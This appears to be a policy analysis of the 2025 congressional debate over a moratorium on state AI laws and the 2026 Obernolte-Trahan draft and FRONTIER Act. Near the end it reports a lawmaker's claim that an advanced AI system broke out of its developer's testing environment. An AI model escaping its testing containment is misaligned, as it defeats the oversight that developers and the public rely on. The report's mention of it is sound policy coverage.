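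Thierer and Fry both said that European businesses spent 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations, a figure they took from a Wall Street Journal article. Fry said it came from a survey. The figure covers regulation in general, and much of the AI Act had yet to take effect. Without a matching figure for American businesses, it is impossible to tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to Europe. The article also reported that two-thirds of European businesses did not understand their duties under the act, which is better evidence for Thierer's complaint about complexity.

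Heather said the United States had produced 40 state-of-the-art AI models in 2024, compared with China's 15 and Europe's three. That count doesn't measure quality. Bhargava thought many Chinese models were 85% to 90% of the way to the best American ones, which would be a much narrower gap than the count suggests. Heather also said private AI investment in the United States was 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's. Britain had left the EU before the AI Act became law, so the comparison with Britain is weak evidence about the act.

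Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked the most direct question about cost. He asked Heather for data on what contradictory state laws would cost and what a national standard would gain. Heather repeated the 330,000-euro figure, then said he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with laws such as Colorado's, because they were not yet being enforced. On the gains, he cited an estimate that AI could add about $16 trillion to the world economy. That estimate covers AI as a whole and does not show how much would be lost if state laws differed.

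Heather's admission means that the majority was asking Congress to give up state protections in return for savings that nobody had estimated. The costs could still be large. Congress sometimes has to act before a law's effects can be measured, and waiting could let incompatible rules take hold.

### Startups without compliance staff

The argument about startups does not depend on those figures, because much of the cost of learning and following a law is the same for a small company as for a large one. A compliance cost of 330,000 euros would take a third of a startup's one-million-euro budget but a tiny share of a ten-billion-euro budget. If each state adds its own requirements, the costs grow, and large companies may gain an advantage over small rivals.

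Before joining General Catalyst, Bhargava had founded a company dealing in digital assets, which operated under different rules in different states. He said it struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to examine each state's law. Large technology companies, by contrast, had "buildings full of lawyers." Obernolte similarly denied that the moratorium was a gift to those companies, saying it would protect "two innovators in a garage" trying to start the next Google.

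Bhargava's experience is the best evidence the majority had, though it comes from finance, where the rules may be heavier than those for AI. It also doesn't show that a moratorium is the right solution. Congress could exempt small companies from state AI laws but not the largest ones. The committee's Republicans later did something similar in the SECURE Data Act, which exempts most small companies. The moratorium made no such distinction, so it would have freed both Google and two-person startups from state AI rules.

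Kak replied that small businesses are also customers of AI companies and need protection from false claims about what a product can do. She added that when something goes wrong, large developers tend to blame the smaller companies that use their models, but don't give them enough information to find or fix the problem. If so, a law that made large developers disclose more could help startups. Kak also doubted that startups were as independent as the majority implied, because many relied on the largest companies for computing power and access to customers.

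### Precedents from the 1990s

Thierer had modeled his proposal on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. He told the subcommittee that the act had prevented "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on the internet, and that the moratorium would likewise limit state rules that burdened interstate commerce.

Both measures restrain the states without creating a full set of federal rules, and both aim to stop states from singling out a new technology. The 1998 act shows that Congress can pause state action to help a new industry grow. But as Thierer described it, that act was about taxes. A state that cannot impose a special tax on online sales loses some revenue, but its consumer protection laws are unaffected. A pause on regulation carries further risks, because a state that cannot enforce its AI laws may be unable to prevent the harm those laws were meant to address.

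Bhargava cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. He said states had responded to the early web with a patchwork of laws until Congress, starting in this same subcommittee, passed a national framework that allowed the internet to grow. Because the act set federal rules of its own, it is a better precedent for a national AI standard than for the moratorium. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, called the act the committee's last big law in this area and said Congress should have kept revising its rules as the internet changed. Congress may likewise leave any national standard in place long after it is out of date.

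Bhargava never mentioned the moratorium in his spoken testimony, although Obernolte described him as supporting it with caveats. He asked for a federal framework and warned that having no safeguards could cause "real societal harm." Laurel Lee of Florida asked him whether model cards, which are short documents describing an AI model's purpose, limits and training data, should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses or required of everyone. Bhargava said the government should require them as long as the demands were minimal and officials could review what companies sent. When Lee asked Thierer about federal standards, he supported voluntary ones. Both witnesses wanted AI policy to be national but differed on whether companies should have to follow it. Under the moratorium, states could not have enforced a disclosure rule like Bhargava's while Congress decided.

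## The opposing case: federal protections before limits on state laws

Most of the Democrats who spoke at the May 21 hearing wanted Congress to set national rules for AI, but they objected to stopping states from enforcing their laws when no federal law existed to replace them. Kim Schrier of Washington State, a pediatrician, told Republicans they were acting "in the wrong order" and should pass national protections before dealing with preemption. Kathy Castor of Florida and Yvette Clarke of New York made the same complaint. Clarke added that state laws were people's only recourse until Congress acted. Schakowsky (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, also asked for comprehensive federal legislation to protect consumers.

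Pallone's statement, which Schrier read out, listed the kinds of state law at risk. Some made companies disclose their use of AI, some restricted deepfakes in elections, and some protected people when companies used AI to deny them health care, housing or jobs. Others governed how states and cities themselves bought and used AI, so the ban might have stopped a state from enforcing its own purchasing rules. Pallone also doubted that federal agencies could enforce any national law Congress passed, because the Trump administration was firing technical experts and cutting budgets.

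Kak described the harms she wanted such laws to prevent. A grandmother in Texas got a call asking for bail money in a voice indistinguishable from her grandson's, and a suspicious bank teller intervened. Software in Arkansas cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people, and a system in Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Kak and Castor also spoke of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A lawsuit blames the chatbot for his death. Kak argued that the law has to prevent harms like this because nothing can remedy them afterwards.

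State agencies used the systems in both the Arkansas and Michigan cases. The cases are therefore better evidence that governments need rules for their own use of AI, whether Congress or the states write them, than that AI regulation should be left to the states.

### Privacy law as the foundation

When Clarke asked why a federal privacy law mattered to the debate, Kak called privacy law "the foundation of AI regulation." She argued that AI gives companies more reason to collect personal data and reuse it for purposes people never agreed to, and that chatbots take in sensitive details and sometimes leak them. So she wanted a federal floor with a data minimization rule. She cited the FTC's action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings too long. Kak said Amazon's defense was that it was saving them for AI.

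Kak thought a privacy law would also help competition by limiting large companies' efforts to buy other firms and their data. Pallone, too, wanted a privacy law with data minimization as a response to AI.

The argument works well for harms that depend on personal data. Kak said companies were using secret algorithms and sensitive data to raise prices and hold down wages, and a company cannot base a price on a shopper's browsing history if it may not keep that history. But minimization would do little about a benefits system that makes mistakes with data the agency properly holds, or about a criminal who clones a voice. Minimization also has to be strict to work. The SECURE Data Act lets companies choose the purposes that justify collection, so it would give Kak little of what she asked for.

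### Would a ban bring Congress to the table?

Obernolte argued that a ban would keep states from defending their AI laws against a federal replacement, as he said they had done with privacy. He said no one wanted it to last ten years. He would have preferred "months, not years," but thought the ten-year term would send a message that "everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table."

Trahan (2025), however, in *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, called the ban "another disincentive for us to act urgently, or in time." While states can regulate, companies that dislike differing state rules have a reason to support a federal law. The ban would have given them most of what they wanted without a federal law.

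Trahan's account of the incentives is more convincing. A ten-year ban would have put pressure on people who wanted AI regulated, because they would have had neither state nor federal rules. It would have put much less pressure on companies that were content with no rules. If Obernolte wanted the ban to last only a few months, a limit shorter than ten years would have put more pressure on both sides, because companies would have faced the return of state rules when it ended.

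Later events partly support each of them. A year after the Senate removed the moratorium, Obernolte and Trahan agreed on a draft federal law, so negotiations could start without one. By then, however, California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and Illinois was about to follow. Any national standard now has to displace those laws or leave them in place, the difficulty Obernolte predicted.

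Both parties also cited the report that Obernolte's bipartisan task force published in December 2024. Thierer said it had 273 pages and 85 recommendations, and presented it as material for a national framework. Pallone acknowledged in his opening statement that Republicans had promoted the report, but said it offered broad concepts rather than fully worked-out legislation. According to his summary, the task force found that preemption had benefits and drawbacks and recommended that Congress study it. The report advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did override state AI laws.

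The moratorium did not follow that advice closely. Republicans cited no such study at the hearing, and the committee defined "automated decision system" broadly enough to include ordinary statistical modeling.

### What states could still enforce

Obernolte said critics had misread the moratorium. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he told them to "read the freaking bill" and said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws against fraud and deceptive business practices. Evans, who had spent ten years as a police officer, counted about three pages of exceptions and asked whether states could still keep children safe. Thierer said they could, through laws that treat all technologies alike.

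The committee's text barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to "remove legal impediments" to AI or help people deploy it. They could also enforce laws that sped up its adoption by simplifying processes such as permits, zoning and purchasing. General laws could still apply to AI if they treated it "in the same manner" as other systems with comparable functions. The text also exempted requirements under federal law and reasonable fees.

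Under the ban, a state could not have enforced a law requiring companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot for ten years. Such a law regulates an AI system, and no exception would have applied. It does not remove an obstacle to AI or simplify a permit, and it is not a general law, because it covers chatbots but not comparable systems that don't use AI, such as recorded phone menus. A law requiring every automated service to identify itself, including phone menus, would have had a better chance of surviving.

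The slightly narrower version the House passed would have had the same result, since a duty to disclose is still a form of regulation. But the IAPP reported that it exempted criminal penalties, so a state could probably have kept its chatbot rule by making violations a crime, though not by imposing a small civil fine.

That exemption partly addressed Schrier's warning at the hearing that the ban would stop states from strengthening protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. States could still have prosecuted people under criminal laws on such material, but civil rules aimed specifically at AI would have remained at risk.

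Without its chatbot rule, the state could still have sued a company that passed off a chatbot as a person, but it would usually have had to prove that the company's conduct was misleading. Under the rule, it would only have to show that the required disclosure was missing. Kak said more broadly that general law would leave people to rely on slow, costly lawsuits, and that if such law were enough, companies would not be releasing so many chatbots that exploit children.

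Thierer had good evidence that general law covers AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said that the state's existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security applied to AI as they did to anything else. Two of Kak's own examples also support Thierer's point. The FTC acted against Amazon over voice recordings, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly identified customers, without a new AI law from Congress. But it acted after Amazon had used the recordings and Rite Aid had used its system on the public.

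Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, also hurt the majority's case by citing a Washington Post investigation, which found that New Orleans police had secretly relied on a private company's facial recognition cameras despite a 2022 city ordinance on the technology. Heather answered that since an ordinance already covered the matter, the problem was enforcement and not AI. But the moratorium applied to cities as well as states, so it could have made that kind of ordinance unenforceable.

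### What the states were doing

Guthrie said in his statement that legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills across the country since January, and Obernolte, Thierer and Heather used similar figures. Companies only have to comply with bills that become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of the number introduced. Not all of those would apply to any one company. A law on deepfakes in political advertising, for example, has little effect on a business that sells accounting software.

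Kak said that about half of the proposed state legislation was on deepfakes, and that states had acted on them well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. She named no source for the proportion in her spoken testimony. Like the majority's figure of 1,000, it covers proposals rather than laws that states enforced. If she was right, about 500 bills were still on other subjects, including the broader rules that worried Thierer and Heather. Her figure makes the patchwork look less threatening, but it does not show how burdensome the rest was.

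Colorado's law was the majority's main example of state AI regulation. Kak said it required basic disclosures and assessments of the system's effects when companies used AI in high-impact settings, and she considered these requirements common sense. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in 2024 but warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime" for everyone who developed or deployed AI in the state. Evans, who had voted against the law as a state legislator, read the warning aloud at the hearing. By then Polis had called for a federal law to override Colorado's and endorsed the moratorium.

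Polis's support is strong evidence that opposition to state AI laws extended beyond Republicans and technology companies. But his doubts about Colorado's law concerned its complexity and likely effect on business, and nobody had yet measured either in practice. The state recognized a problem and acted on it without a federal ban. In August 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026.

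Thierer and Guthrie also pointed to other governors. Gavin Newsom of California and the governor of Virginia had each vetoed a major AI bill, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about a "patchwork quilt" of rules. The concern was widely shared, but the vetoes also show that states can stop a bad bill themselves.

Many state officials nevertheless opposed the moratorium. Castor told the hearing that 40 attorneys general had written to Congress in the previous few days. By her account, they argued that states had acted because Congress had failed to address the harms of AI. They wanted to protect state laws on explicit AI-generated material, deepfakes that mislead voters and consumers, algorithms that landlords use to set rents, and spam calls and texts.

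State legislators also objected. The National Conference of State Legislatures wrote to oppose the ban on May 13, the day the markup began, and members of Virginia's General Assembly wrote to their state's delegation two days later. In June, 260 legislators from both parties and all 50 states urged Congress to drop the ban, saying it would keep them from responding to new problems. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* had already described state policymakers' criticism as bipartisan.

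The attorneys general had an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also enforce the general consumer protection laws that Obernolte and Thierer relied on, so their view that those laws were not enough deserves weight.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, so a state law requiring chatbots to identify themselves, which the moratorium would have blocked, would probably remain in force. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists laws on companion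 bots and commercial chatbots among those the draft would not override.

The draft also included the federal duties that were missing in 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the security of unreleased models and the risk of a model getting around human oversight. Outside organizations licensed by a Commerce Department center would audit the developers. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft relied entirely on these private audits and gave no federal agency the power to veto a model's release.

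Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft would also "federalize" the safety laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the sponsor's document is the better source. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, although the federal government could take over a case by filing its own.

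Supporters of stronger state laws were not satisfied with the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor into a "federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The training-data law is a good test of Steinhauser's rule because the public cannot learn from a plan for preventing catastrophes what data a company used to build its model.

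Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further, saying the draft traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return." That is too strong, because the draft would create new federal duties and leave states with power over how people use AI. The line between development and use could still cause disputes. A state might require developers to test a hiring system for bias before selling it, and a company could argue that the rule regulates development.

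The draft also had opponents on the other side. The trade association NetChoice said the audits could expose trade secrets. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter," and leaders of unions representing teachers and flight attendants gave the draft a "hard no." Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

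The same six members introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill would give developers a "single, clear national standard." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the bill's incident-reporting rules by pointing out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

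The bill would override state laws that put new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. States would keep their authority to protect consumers and minors. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft relied on private audits instead of giving the government that kind of power.

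The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Like the SECURE Data Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January.
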